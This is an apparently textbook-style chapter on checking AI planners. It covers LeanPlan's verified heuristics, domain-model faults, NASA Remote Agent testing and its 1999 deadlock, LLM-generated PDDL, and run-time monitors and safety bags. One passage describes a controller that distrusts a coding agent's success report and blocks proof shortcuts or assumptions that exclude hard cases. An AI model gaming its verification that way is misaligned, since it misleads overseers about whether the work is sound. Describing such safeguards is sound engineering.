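The last state is a goal state, so $h(s_n) = 0$, and the estimate at the start is at most the cost of the plan. This is true of every plan, including the cheapest, so the heuristic is admissible. The proofs cover only states that the planner can reach from the initial state, which is enough because a search never encounters any others.

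The heuristic for Miconic, the domain about lifts and passengers, shows how this works. It considers only passengers who have not yet reached their destinations. $W$ is the set of those still waiting, and $R$ is the set of those riding in the lift. $F$ is the set of floors that the lift still has to visit, either to collect or to deliver somebody, not counting the floor where it is now. The estimate is

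$$h = 2|W| + |R| + |F|.$$

A waiting passenger needs two actions, boarding and leaving, while a riding passenger only has to leave. Each floor in $F$ needs at least one move. Suppose passengers are waiting on floors 1 and 2, both want to go to floor 3, and the lift is at floor 0. Then $|W| = 2$, $|R| = 0$ and $F$ contains floors 1, 2 and 3, so the estimate is 4 + 0 + 3 = 7.

| Action | Waiting | Riding | Floors in F | Estimate afterwards |
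|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at floor 0 | 2 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| Move to floor 1 | 2 | 0 | 2, 3 | 6 |
| First passenger boards | 1 | 1 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Move to floor 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second passenger boards | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Move to floor 3 | 0 | 2 | none | 2 |
| First passenger leaves | 0 | 1 | none | 1 |
| Second passenger leaves | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The plan has seven actions, so the estimate is exact. The proof that the heuristic is admissible in general goes through each kind of action. A move removes at most one floor from $F$ and doesn't affect the passenger counts. When somebody boards, $2|W| + |R|$ falls by one. $F$ doesn't shrink, because the passenger boards at the current floor, which $F$ already leaves out. The same argument applies when somebody leaves. Every action costs 1, and none lowers the estimate by more than 1.

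The heuristic can still be too low. If one passenger wants to go from floor 1 to floor 2 and another from 2 to 1, the estimate from floor 0 is 6, but the shortest plan has 7 actions because the lift has to visit one of the floors twice. A* may then examine extra states, but it still finds a shortest plan.

### Assumptions about the task

These arguments depend on facts that PDDL doesn't enforce. For example, a task file could give one passenger two destinations. If the lift is at floor 0 and the passenger is waiting on floor 1, with floors 2 and 3 as destinations, counting both would give an estimate of 5. That would be too high if the passenger can be delivered to either floor, because four actions are then enough.

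LeanPlan therefore has the language model write the assumptions behind its proof as automatic checks on the objects, initial state and goal. The planner runs these checks before each search and does not use the heuristic on a task that fails any of them.

The checks also exposed an error in a Floortile training task from the 2023 planning competition. In Floortile, robots move over a grid and paint its tiles. The task placed a robot on a tile but also listed that tile as clear, so a second robot could move onto it. Pereira and colleagues reported the error, and the task has since been corrected. A plan validator such as VAL wouldn't have caught it, because a plan that put both robots on the same tile would have met every precondition and been valid for the task as written.

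### How the system gets its proofs

A separate program first translates the PDDL domain into Lean. A coding agent based on the language model GPT-5.6 Sol then receives the translation, the training tasks and a library of proofs that apply to all domains. It writes a heuristic, runs the planner, and tries to prove the two properties. One of its tools searches reachable states for an action that lowers the estimate too much. If the tool finds one, no proof can exist, and the agent has to change the heuristic. The agent keeps revising until it judges that it can't improve the heuristic further. On average it tried about ten versions per domain, which took 70 minutes and cost $17.30.

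An automated controller checks the files the agent leaves behind rather than relying on the agent's own report of success. It rejects the files if they add a new axiom or use a Lean command that skips a proof or trusts unverified code. Otherwise, it rebuilds the planner and the proofs from scratch.

The controller requires more than a correct proof, because a heuristic that always returns zero is admissible but gives the search no guidance. With the new heuristic, LeanPlan must also solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and expand fewer states in total on the tasks that both solve. The agent could make its proof easier by adding assumptions that exclude difficult cases, so the controller requires the assumptions to hold in every training task.

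The agent produced an accepted heuristic and proof for each of the 13 domains. Ten came from the 2023 competition. The other three were new and unpublished, so the language model can't have seen them in training. Each planner had five minutes per task.

| Test tasks | Number | LeanPlan solved | Scorpion solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten competition domains | 900 | 281 | 221 |
| Three new domains | 270 | 67 | 51 |

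Much of LeanPlan's lead over Scorpion in the competition domains came from Spanner, where a worker collects spanners to tighten nuts. LeanPlan's heuristic detects when too few spanners are left, and LeanPlan solved 72 of the 90 Spanner tasks to Scorpion's 30. In the other nine domains, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks and Scorpion 191, though Scorpion was ahead in four of them. On competition tasks with more objects than any training task in the same domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion 13, so the heuristics weren't limited to the task sizes they were developed on. Pereira and colleagues ran the agent only once per domain, so the results don't show how much its success varies from run to run.

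LeanPlan's checks on assumptions rejected only three of the 1,170 test tasks, all in a new domain about moving water between tanks. Scorpion solved one of the three. A more varied set of training tasks might have forced the agent to find a proof with weaker assumptions.

LeanPlan accepts only classical tasks in which every action costs 1, so it can't plan for a rover that has to weigh a long drive against a short one. It also can't certify that a task is unsolvable. Its heuristics return whole numbers, so the planner uses $2^{40}$, about a trillion, to stand for infinity and discards any state whose estimate reaches that number. A discarded state can't have a plan shorter than $2^{40}$ steps, but it may have a longer one, as the row of sixty switches does. When the search runs out of states, LeanPlan therefore reports only that it found no plan. The guarantee of optimality also depends on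 parts that the proofs don't cover, including Lean's compiler and the code that reads PDDL files.

### Proofs about a faulty domain model

All these guarantees are relative to the domain model. If transmit has no antenna precondition, a verified validator would accept the four-step plan that fails on the real rover, and an optimality certificate could correctly show that no shorter plan exists. If the precondition is misnamed antenna-up, the planner can produce a valid certificate that the mission is impossible, although the real rover could complete it in five steps.

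LeanPlan's checks found the Floortile error because the agent's proof relied on the fact that an occupied tile is not clear. No proof about the rover's heuristic would rely on the fact that the radio works only with the antenna up, since the domain model doesn't connect the two. LeanPlan checks the actions in the domain file only to confirm that they match the actions in the proof. If the precondition that the antenna is up was missing when the agent wrote the proof, the file passes this check while the precondition is missing and fails once it is added.

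## Writing domain knowledge and checking it before use

A plan validator checks a plan against the domain model but does not check the model itself. To check the model, engineers have to compare it with something else, such as another part of the same file, a separate list of requirements, or the robot.

### From the expert to the running system

The people who know a robot best rarely write its domain model. A radio engineer knows that the antenna must be up before the rover transmits, but may think this too obvious to mention. The programmer who interviews the engineer then writes a transmit action without that precondition, so the model is wrong even though neither of them said anything false.

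An action can have too much in it as well as too little:

| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Transmitting doesn't require a raised antenna | The plan fails on the real rover |
| Surplus precondition | Transmitting requires daylight, because every test took place by day | The planner misses plans that would work at night |
| Missing effect | Drilling doesn't use up battery charge | The rover runs out of power |
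| Surplus effect | Raising the antenna also opens the solar panels, as on an older rover | The planner relies on charging that never happens |

Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, give two reasons why such models are hard to provide. Writing them takes effort and expertise, which they think is manageable because many users can share one model of a skill such as opening a door, and language models are getting better at writing models from descriptions. A formal model may also be unable to capture everything about the world that matters. They consider this the deeper problem and suggest replanning to compensate for inaccuracies. Replanning works when the robot notices that something has gone wrong, but the rover with the folded antenna does not notice.

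As a domain model grows, its parts can also come to conflict. Suppose one engineer models how long each drive takes on flat ground, and another writes a heater schedule that assumes no drive lasts more than ten minutes. If someone later adds hills to the model, some drives may take longer than that, and the heater schedule will no longer fit them. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports this kind of problem in Remote Agent, the software that controlled a NASA spacecraft in 1999. Small changes to its models needed laborious analysis, because different parts could rest on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down.

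The components of one robot can hold different models too. In Wertheim and Brafman's example, a planner represents a place only as "kitchen", while the navigation program needs its coordinates. If somebody changes the coordinates, the planner's model stays the same, so the planner may still allow two minutes for a trip that now takes five.

### Comparing rules with each other

Some decision mechanisms use if-then rules, and a program can find certain faults in them without knowing anything about the domain. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described such checks for expert systems in 1982. Suppose a rover classifies the ground as firm, sandy, crusted or rocky, its charge is either high or low, and it has four rules:

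1. If the ground is firm, drive.
2. If the charge is low, stop.
3. If the ground is sandy and the charge is high, drive slowly.
4. If the ground is crusted and the charge is high, stop.

There are eight possible situations:

| Ground | High charge | Low charge |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Drive | Drive and stop |
| Sandy | Drive slowly | Stop |
| Crusted | Stop | Stop |
| Rocky | No rule applies | Stop |

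Rules 1 and 2 contradict each other when the ground is firm and the charge is low. The rover's action then may depend on which rule comes first in the file. No rule covers rocky ground when the charge is high.

A checker can find contradictions by comparing rules in pairs, looking for two that can apply in the same situation but have incompatible conclusions. A thousand rules make 499,500 pairs, which a computer can still check quickly. Finding gaps, or situations that no rule covers, can take far more computation. Such a situation has to break at least one condition of every rule. If the conditions are yes-or-no and each rule has three of them, finding one is the logic problem 3-SAT.

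Rules can also be redundant or circular. A fifth rule, "if the ground is sandy and the charge is low, stop", would add nothing to rule 2. It would do no harm until somebody changed one of the two rules and forgot the other. Circular rules depend on each other, such as "if a route is approved, it is safe" and "if a route is safe, it is approved". The rover can't use either rule until it learns from another source that the route is safe or approved.

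The checker can't determine whether rule 1 or rule 2 is right, or whether the rover will ever encounter rocks. It would also accept a set of rules that consistently treated thin crust as firm ground.

### Types, invariants and model checking

PDDL files can declare a type for each object, such as place or instrument. A checker can then reject drive(base, camera), because a camera is not a place. It can also reject undeclared facts, such as when transmit requires antenna-up but the file declares only antenna-raised. If the file declares both, the type check passes, but a slightly more thorough program can still report that no action makes antenna-up true.

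An invariant is a statement that holds in every state the rover can reach, such as "the rover is in exactly one place". A checker only has to confirm that it holds at the start and that no action can break it, as with a certificate that no plan exists. Driving keeps this example true by removing the rover's old location and adding the new one. If the programmer forgot to remove the old location, the check fails at the drive action.

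When no such short argument is available, model checking can test the property. A model checker explores every state a system can reach. If it finds one that breaks a stated property, it returns the steps that led there. Suppose an engineer states that the rover never transmits with its antenna folded. In the faulty domain model, the model checker would soon find a counterexample in which the rover drives to A, photographs it and transmits. John Penix, Charles Pecheur and Klaus Havelund applied model checking to planner domain models in 1998.

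The number of states grows so fast with the number of sites that engineers usually have to simplify a model before checking it this way, and the simplification may remove the fault. The check also covers only the properties somebody thinks of, and an engineer who thinks of the antenna while listing them could have put the precondition into the model directly. The check is most useful when different people write the properties and the model, because they are less likely to forget the same thing.

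### Who decides which plan is right?

Engineers can also test a domain model with plans they know should work and plans they know should fail. A test suite with only good plans misses models that allow too much. For example, the faulty rover model correctly accepts a plan that raises the antenna before transmitting. The fault shows when the model also accepts a plan that transmits with the antenna folded, which the real rover can't carry out. Good plans can reveal a surplus precondition. If the model requires daylight for transmitting, it rejects a good plan for the night.

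A person or program has to judge which plans are good, and software testers call this judge an oracle. *Oracle Improvement* (2019) defines the oracle problem as finding oracles "capable of detecting all and only faulty behaviours exercised during testing". This may be easy for simple software, such as a program that puts a list in alphabetical order, because anybody can check the result. But a planner may return any of thousands of acceptable plans, and an expert may need an hour to judge one.

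Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) write in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* that "there is little point in validating the model against itself". So they needed a second description of correct behaviour that spacecraft engineers could check more easily than the domain model.

### Testing NASA's Remote Agent

Remote Agent was the first artificial intelligence system to control a NASA spacecraft. It flew on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test new technology. Operators gave it goals, such as running the ion engine for about twelve hours and photographing asteroids for navigation, and it generated the commands to achieve them.

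It had three main components. The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. The executive broke those tasks into commands and carried them out, running many processes at once. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to detect failures and suggest remedies. Each component combined a general-purpose engine with models of the spacecraft, which differed in their level of detail.

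Engineers tested the software on six test beds before the flight. The more closely a test bed resembled the spacecraft, the fewer tests they could run on it:

| Test bed | Equipment | Top speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix | Workstations with the team's own simulators | 35 times real time | 269 for the planner, on each of six releases |
| Babybed | Ordinary processor with the team's simulators | 7 times real time | More than 300, on each of six releases |
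| Radbed | Flight processor with the team's simulators | Real time | Shared the Babybed's tests |
| Papabed | Flight processor with the mission's simulators | Real time | 10, once |
| Hotbench | Spare flight hardware | Real time | 10, on two releases |
| DS1 testbed | Spare flight hardware | Real time | 2, on the final release |

This makes about 600 different tests and more than 3,400 runs. Bernard and colleagues put the work at six months for four half-time engineers.

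Even so, the tests covered very little of what could happen. Smith and colleagues described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the direction the spacecraft was facing and whether the camera switch worked. The values they chose for these parameters can combine in about 30 billion ways, including some that operating rules excluded. The team therefore used 126 tests that together contained every permitted pair of values. In another 119 tests, they changed one value at a time from a mission known to work, to make the cause of a failure easier to find.

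A program acted as the oracle. *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, by Feather and Smith, describes its development from pilot studies. The program loaded each plan into a database and checked it in two ways. It automatically translated every constraint in the domain model into a logical statement and tested whether the plan satisfied that statement. A constraint might require the spacecraft to point at an asteroid for as long as the camera photographs it. A violation meant that the planning engine had not enforced its model.

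The program also tested each plan against a small set of requirements that the team had written separately in logic and that spacecraft engineers had reviewed in English. If a plan obeyed the model but broke a requirement, the model was probably at fault. According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, the program also cross-checked redundant information within a plan and reported how each constraint was or wasn't satisfied. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this check could still be wrong, because the requirements might be incomplete or their English versions inaccurate.

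Automated testing of the planner still took a lot of work. One round took 5.6 weeks of work, of which running the tests took only 0.1. Updating and debugging the tests and tools took three weeks, largely because the domain model and the interfaces kept changing. People also had to analyze the test oracle's output, because it showed which requirement a plan had broken but not why.

### What the tests found

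Developers and testers filed 580 problem reports over two years, a few of them only reminders or requests. Of the 233 reports about the planner, about 45% concerned its domain model and fewer than 10% concerned its engine. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, count more than 800 bugs in six months. Their count is higher, probably because developers fixed many bugs without filing a report.

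The systematic tests found 74 of the 84 known bugs that made the planner return a wrong plan or no plan in time. They found only about half of the known bugs in the engine and the interfaces. One bug they missed depended on three quantities at once: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation session, and the length of a turn. Testing every pair of values can't reliably expose such a bug. The team found this one by luck while putting the system together.

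The tests also wrongly assumed that turns would take up to 20 minutes, when real turns could take more than an hour. A few months before the flight, the mission's managers replaced the six-day plan of work with a two-day one. The shorter schedule had little slack, and the planner began to run out of time. Its knowledge was good enough for these tasks, but its search kept revisiting earlier choices without finding a plan.

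The team didn't have time to redo all the tests, so they designed the two-day mission to avoid the difficult combinations and looked for start times at which the shape of the plan would change. They found 25 among the 172,800 possible start times and wrote 88 tests around them. These tests exposed two more bugs and suggested that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of start times, so the team prepared a procedure for such a failure.

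By then the team was leaving some known faults in place. From January 1999, a board had to approve every change to the software. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each correction would have produced a system that nobody had fully tested, so the board often preferred to have the mission avoid situations that could trigger the fault.

### An error found in 1997

A separate NASA group had tried model checking on the Executive two years before the flight. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they reduced about 3,000 lines of the Executive's core code to a 500-line model for the model checker SPIN. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks. SPIN then explored a version of it in at most 20 seconds.

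The group checked two properties: before a task ends, it must release everything it has reserved, and it must be stopped if a condition it depends on no longer holds. SPIN found five errors, of which four violated one of these properties and one only wasted time. The Executive's developers acknowledged that testing would probably have missed them.

One error was in a process that watched for changes on the spacecraft. It compared an event counter with the last value it had seen and, if the counter hadn't changed, slept until the next event. If an event arrived after the comparison but before the process fell asleep, the process missed it and went to sleep anyway. The group suggested making the comparison and the wait a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes can't interrupt.

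### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. The planner's first search went differently from the rehearsal the day before, which worried the engineers. They later found that the spacecraft and the Papabed had different versions of a file listing asteroids. The planner had solved a slightly different problem, and its plan was correct.

At about seven the next morning, the engineers noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine on schedule. The spacecraft was in no danger, and the rest of Remote Agent was working, but the Executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The engineers gathered information about the problem and ended the experiment, which had achieved about 70% of its objectives.

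The fault was in the Executive's plan-execution code. It was not in the planner or in any domain model. Two threads, which are processes that run side by side within a program, had each stopped to wait for the other:

1. Thread A checked for new events and found none.
2. Before A went to sleep, thread B signalled an event and then waited for a reply from A.
3. A went to sleep, waiting for the event that had just happened.

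In 1997, a check with SPIN had found the same kind of error in a different part of the Executive. That check could not have caught this one, because programmers wrote the faulty code after it ended. The group also intended only to evaluate the method and did not have the staff to check the whole Executive.

Testing missed the fault because it occurred only if B signaled in the brief interval between A's check and its wait, and testers could not control when the computer switched between threads. The two threads had run this code thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. The test plan also concentrated on the domain models, and the team expected those tests to exercise the engines as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues thought this reasonable for code that had worked unchanged for years, but not for new code. They concluded that engineers should formally verify the engines, and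 that several missions could share the cost because the engines stay the same.

Havelund's group then tried to find the fault without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who had no hints, built a small model of those lines, and a model checker reported the deadlock. The exercise took a weekend, but it was easier than a pre-flight check of the Executive would have been, because the group knew a fault existed and recognised the pattern from 1997.

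The Remote Agent team wrote a correction within days, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had been tested too little. They flew a new six-hour mission on 21 May with the fault still in place, judging that the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. It didn't, but a message about the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the software's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error was harmless, and Remote Agent met its remaining objectives.

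The planner made no errors in flight, but this is only weak evidence that its domain model was sound. It controlled the spacecraft for less than two days in total, on missions the team had designed around the planner's known weaknesses. Smith and colleagues wrote that they still had no objective measure of its reliability.

### Domain models written by language models

Language models can now write PDDL in minutes, which makes the oracle problem more pressing. Someone who receives a finished domain model may check only that a planner can use it, without thinking about each action as they would have to when writing it by hand.

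In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026) gave language models English descriptions of eight domains and had them write one action at a time. A program assembled the actions into a domain model and checked it for faults. It used the plan validator VAL to test whether known good plans worked in the new model. It also used landmarks, each of which here is a set of actions, and every valid plan contains at least one action from the set. If none of the plans made with the new model contained an action from a landmark, the language model received a message about it.

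Each message led to a revised domain model. The system often had several messages to choose from, so it treated the revisions as a search problem. It kept a tree of domain models and preferred those that rejected fewer of the good plans. The search ended when a model accepted all the good plans or after 15 steps.

If the rover's domain model lacks the antenna precondition, it still accepts every good plan, so VAL finds no errors. But raise-antenna is a landmark, since every mission that transmits requires it. If the new model's plans never raise the antenna, landmark feedback exposes the fault.

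To score the results, Oswald and colleagues compared each generated model with a correct reference model that the language model never saw. They tested whether plans from each model worked in the other. If $P$ is a set of plans from the reference model and $P'$ a set from the generated one, the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{plans in } P \text{ valid in the generated model}}{|P|} + \frac{\text{plans in } P' \text{ valid in the reference model}}{|P'|}\right).$$

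In the rover's case, all the reference plans would work in the faulty model. If none of the faulty model's own plans raised the antenna before transmitting, none would work in the reference model, and the score would be 50%. These are the average scores over 20 runs in each domain:

| Language model | No feedback | Good plans | Landmarks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 44% | 46% | 51% | 48% |
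| GPT-5 nano | 46% | 65% | 61% | 66% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 68% | 72% | 71% |

Most of the improvement came from the feedback itself. With GPT-5 mini, the search gained at most four points over choosing messages at random. With both kinds of feedback, it produced at least one perfect domain model in every domain, but only 34 of its 160 runs were perfect. A user without the reference model would not have known which runs those were. All three language models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so newer ones would probably score higher.

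This score does measure agreement with an intended meaning, as far as the reference model captures it. But a perfect score doesn't prove agreement, because it is based on five test problems per domain and at most a hundred plans from the reference model for each problem.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, studied an easier task. They supplied a correct domain model, and the language model wrote only the problem file, with the objects, initial state and goal. A file passed if it had no syntax errors, used the domain's vocabulary correctly, and led to a plan that VAL accepted. A second call to a language model, the critic, also had to judge that the file matched the English description. If a file failed, the language model received the errors and tried again, up to three attempts in all.

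Most of these checks show only that the output runs. If a description says the rover must transmit a picture and return to base, but the file leaves out the return, a planner will find a valid plan that leaves the rover at the site, and only the critic could catch the omission. Rosa and colleagues therefore compared the files with reference files afterwards. They tested whether the two had the same structure, apart from the names of objects, and for some domains they could also test whether they had the same meaning. The table shows results without an example in the prompt, for simple tasks from the Planetarium benchmark and for harder ones that involve time or quantities.

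| Language model | Simple: passed | Simple: same meaning | Simple: same structure | Harder: passed | Harder: same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 27% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% | 81% | 98% | 7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 93% | 25% |

On the simple tasks, all 59 of GPT-5.5's completed files passed every check, yet four differed in meaning from the reference. The harder tasks had no test of meaning, so their results are more difficult to interpret. A different structure doesn't prove that a file is wrong, since almost a quarter of Opus 4.7's files for the simple tasks differed in structure but all had the right meaning. Some mismatches in the harder tasks were real faults, though, such as leaving out the quantity that the planner should minimise.

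The critic, which was meant to catch faults of meaning, was unreliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. It had accepted three files that didn't match their descriptions and rejected eight that did. Wrong rejections can do damage because the language model then changes a correct file. In one set of tasks, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's files that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% during repair.

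Reference files are usually unavailable outside benchmarks, and they can have faults too. If the reference model for the rover lacked the antenna precondition, a generated model that correctly included it would reject some of the reference plans and score lower as a result.

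## Detecting errors while the system runs

If engineers don't find the missing antenna precondition before launch, the only chance to catch it is during the mission, when software on the rover can compare what happens with what should happen.

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) describe a trend away from ensuring correctness at design time and towards checking for errors while the system runs. In traditional risk analysis, designers list the causes of danger in advance and build in a remedy for each. Sifakis and Harel consider a complete list unrealistic for a machine in surroundings as complex as a road.

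Every run-time check compares the machine's behaviour with some standard, such as a deadline, a range of normal values, the domain model or a list of safety rules. The check misses any fault that doesn't make the machine violate that standard.

### Deadlines and plausible values

A timing check needs only a clock and a regular signal from the program it watches. The usual form is a watchdog, a timer that the program must keep resetting. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and raises an alarm. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre, 2015) mentions a museum tour guide and a football-playing robot that used such timers. A watchdog can detect a deadlock like the one that stopped Remote Agent's Executive in 1999.

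A watchdog doesn't check the program's answers, so a planner that returns a useless plan within two seconds passes. Deadlines are also hard to set for planners because search times vary widely. A limit of one minute will stop a search that has frozen, but also one that would have found a plan after 70 seconds.

A plausibility check tests whether a value could be true. The simplest kind compares one number with a fixed range, so a battery reading of 130% raises an alarm. Other checks compare several numbers. If a rover's top speed is 5 centimetres a second, and two position readings taken a minute apart differ by 50 metres, at least one of the readings must be wrong.

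These checks miss values that are wrong but possible. When the rover's wheels slip and it stops three metres short of site A, "at A" is still a plausible position. Crestani and colleagues also complain that developers usually add such checks to the code wherever they need them, with no overall design. This can make it hard to find out which values a robot checks.

### The plan and its results

The rover can also validate each plan before carrying it out, as the plan validator VAL does. Starting from the current state, it uses the domain model to check each step in turn and raises the alarm if a step's preconditions don't hold. This catches bugs in the planning engine and impossible steps in a language model's plan, but it can't catch faults in the domain model it uses.

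Validation is also useful after the rover has set off. Suppose the domain model is correct and the rover raises its antenna at base, but a jolt on the way to A folds it again. If the rover validates the rest of its plan at A, starting from the state its sensors detect, it finds that a later transmission is no longer possible and can add a step to raise the antenna well before it tries to transmit.

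Outcome monitoring compares the predicted result of each action with sensor readings taken afterwards. The difference is called a residual, and the monitor raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold. If the rover should have driven 10 metres and a camera-based measurement gives 7, the residual is 3 metres.

The threshold is a compromise. Suppose the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a metre:

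| Threshold | Normal drives that raise an alarm | Drives 1 metre short that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | 1 in 370 | 16% |
| 1 metre | 1 in 22 | 50% |

With either threshold, the monitor would almost certainly detect the 3-metre shortfall. Small errors are harder to distinguish from noise, and a lower threshold catches more of them but also causes more false alarms.

A monitor also misses any effect that the domain model doesn't list or that no sensor measures. Crestani and colleagues found that monitoring in robots mostly covers faults in sensors and motors, for which engineers can write equations of normal behaviour. Engineers can seldom write a comparable equation for whether a picture has reached the people who wanted it.

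### The safety bag

A safety bag checks each command before it takes effect, using the machine's current state and a set of safety rules. It blocks any command that would lead to a state the rules forbid.

Railways were early users of such checks. An interlocking is equipment that stops signallers from setting signals and points in a combination that could make trains collide. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a safety module for ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking then under development in Austria. The prototype was to contain 100 to 200 safety requirements, written as if-then rules. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) reports that ELEKTRA uses two channels with different designs to guard against design faults. The first installation went into operation in 1989, and about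 15 were running by 1995.

LAAS-CNRS, the laboratory where Lussier worked, built R2C (the Requests and Replies Checker), a safety bag for robots. Ingrand explains in *LAAS architecture* that R2C sits between the software that makes decisions and the modules that run the sensors and motors. It receives every request to those modules and every report they send back, so it can track what each module is doing. The operator supplies a formal model of permitted and forbidden states, which R2C uses to decide which requests to reject.

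The safety bag has to be fast, because the robot waits for it to check every command. Py and Ingrand (2004), in *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots*, gave R2C a data structure similar to an ordered binary decision diagram. This is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the system's state, and no path through it repeats a question. If 60 yes-or-no facts describe the state, a check takes at most 60 questions, whereas a planner may have to search about 10¹⁸ states. The chart can become very large, but engineers build it before the mission and can formally verify it then. In experiments on the laboratory's robots, R2C caught design errors in the decision software that would have been disastrous.

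A safety bag misses any danger for which nobody has written a rule. One that only blocks commands also can't help when the planner fails to send a command that is needed, such as switching on a heater before a freezing night.

### The antenna fault under all five checks

With the faulty domain model, the rover has a seven-step plan to photograph sites A and B, transmit both pictures from B and drive home. Its antenna stays folded throughout. The first transmission is step 5.

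| Check | Does it detect the fault? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | No. The planner answers in time and each transmission takes as long as it should. | – |
| Plausibility | No. Every value is in its normal range. | – |
| Plan validation | No. Every step is applicable according to the domain model. | – |
| Outcome monitoring | Only if the rover waits for the orbiter to confirm that it has received the picture. | After step 5 |
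| Safety bag | Only if a rule forbids transmitting with the antenna folded and a sensor reports the antenna's position. | Before step 5 takes effect |

Without the confirmation or the rule, the first sign of trouble is that no pictures arrive on Earth. Either one lets the rover detect the problem at B, while both pictures are still in its memory. If the rover deleted each picture as soon as the radio finished sending it, detecting the problem at B would be too late.

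The safety bag acts earlier than the monitor, but its designers have to know what the designers of the domain model overlooked. This is possible. For example, a radio engineer might have asked for the rule to protect the transmitter without seeing the domain model. The monitor, which waits for the orbiter's confirmation, doesn't depend on anyone having thought about antennas. It checks the result the mission is meant to achieve, so it would also reveal a broken cable or a wrong radio frequency.

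Each check misses different errors, so designers often combine several. The planner in *Fault tolerant planning*, for example, has four complementary mechanisms to detect planning errors.

### What a failed action leaves open

Suppose the rover transmits a picture and does not receive the confirmation it expects. The domain model may lack a precondition, the orbiter may be behind a hill, the transmitter may be broken, or the picture may have arrived but the confirmation was lost. The rover has the same evidence in all four cases.

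Trying again narrows the possibilities a little. If passing interference blocks one transmission in ten, and the attempts are independent, five failures in a row have a probability of

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001.$$

After five failed attempts, the cause is probably something lasting, but it could be a folded antenna, a broken transmitter or, if the rover has stayed in place, a hill. Attempts made within a few minutes of each other also may not be independent.

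The rover could find out more by changing one thing at a time. If it raised the antenna and the next transmission succeeded, the antenna would be the likely cause. However, the planner has no reason to try this, because its faulty domain model contains no link between the antenna and the radio.

Crestani and colleagues keep detection separate from diagnosis. A detector usually picks up a failure, which may be the last in a chain of effects, so diagnosis has to trace it back to its origin. Their system does this partly from the pattern of alarms. If a wheel motor jams, both the wheel speed and the robot's position will differ from their predicted values, but if the wheel spins on loose sand, only the position will. Such patterns can help distinguish a faulty motor from slippery ground, but not whether the domain model should have listed the sand as slippery or the ground was firm until a storm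 the night before.

### False alarms

Suppose 1 command in 100,000 is dangerous, and a check blocks 99% of dangerous commands but also 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million commands, the check blocks 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. That is about 100 false alarms for each dangerous command it blocks.

In general, if a fraction $p$ of commands is dangerous, and the check blocks a fraction $d$ of the dangerous commands and a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones, then

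$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,d}.$$

Raising $d$ from 99% to 100% hardly changes the ratio of false alarms to true ones. To bring that ratio down to one to one, the engineers would have to reduce wrongful blocks from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

A rover that issued one command a second would trigger a false alarm about every 17 minutes and issue a dangerous command about every 28 hours. A Mars rover that enters safe mode can sit idle for hours or days until new commands arrive from Earth. If every alarm put the rover in safe mode, it would almost never move.

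One remedy is to run a second check on whatever the first one blocks. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it reduces the 10,000 false alarms to 10 and still blocks 98 of the 100 dangerous commands. The mistakes won't be independent if both checks read the same faulty sensor. A simple second check is to wait a moment and look again, since a stray reading will often be gone by then. But if the danger is real, waiting delays the machine's reaction.

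### Faulty rules and unsafe stops

Safety rules are written-down knowledge too, so they can have the same kinds of fault as a domain model. A rule may be missing, too strict or wrong, or it may be correct on its own but conflict with the rest of the system.

Suppose engineers have corrected the rover's domain model, and its safety bag has a rule against driving with the antenna up, because a bump could snap it off. The planner doesn't take this rule into account. One of its shortest plans is to raise the antenna at B, transmit both pictures and drive home. Another is to drive home first and transmit from there. If the planner picks the plan that transmits from B, the safety bag blocks the drive home. The domain model has no action for lowering the antenna, so the rover is stuck at B, even though the danger is real and every action in the domain model is accurate. Testing the domain model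 or the safety bag alone would not have revealed the problem.

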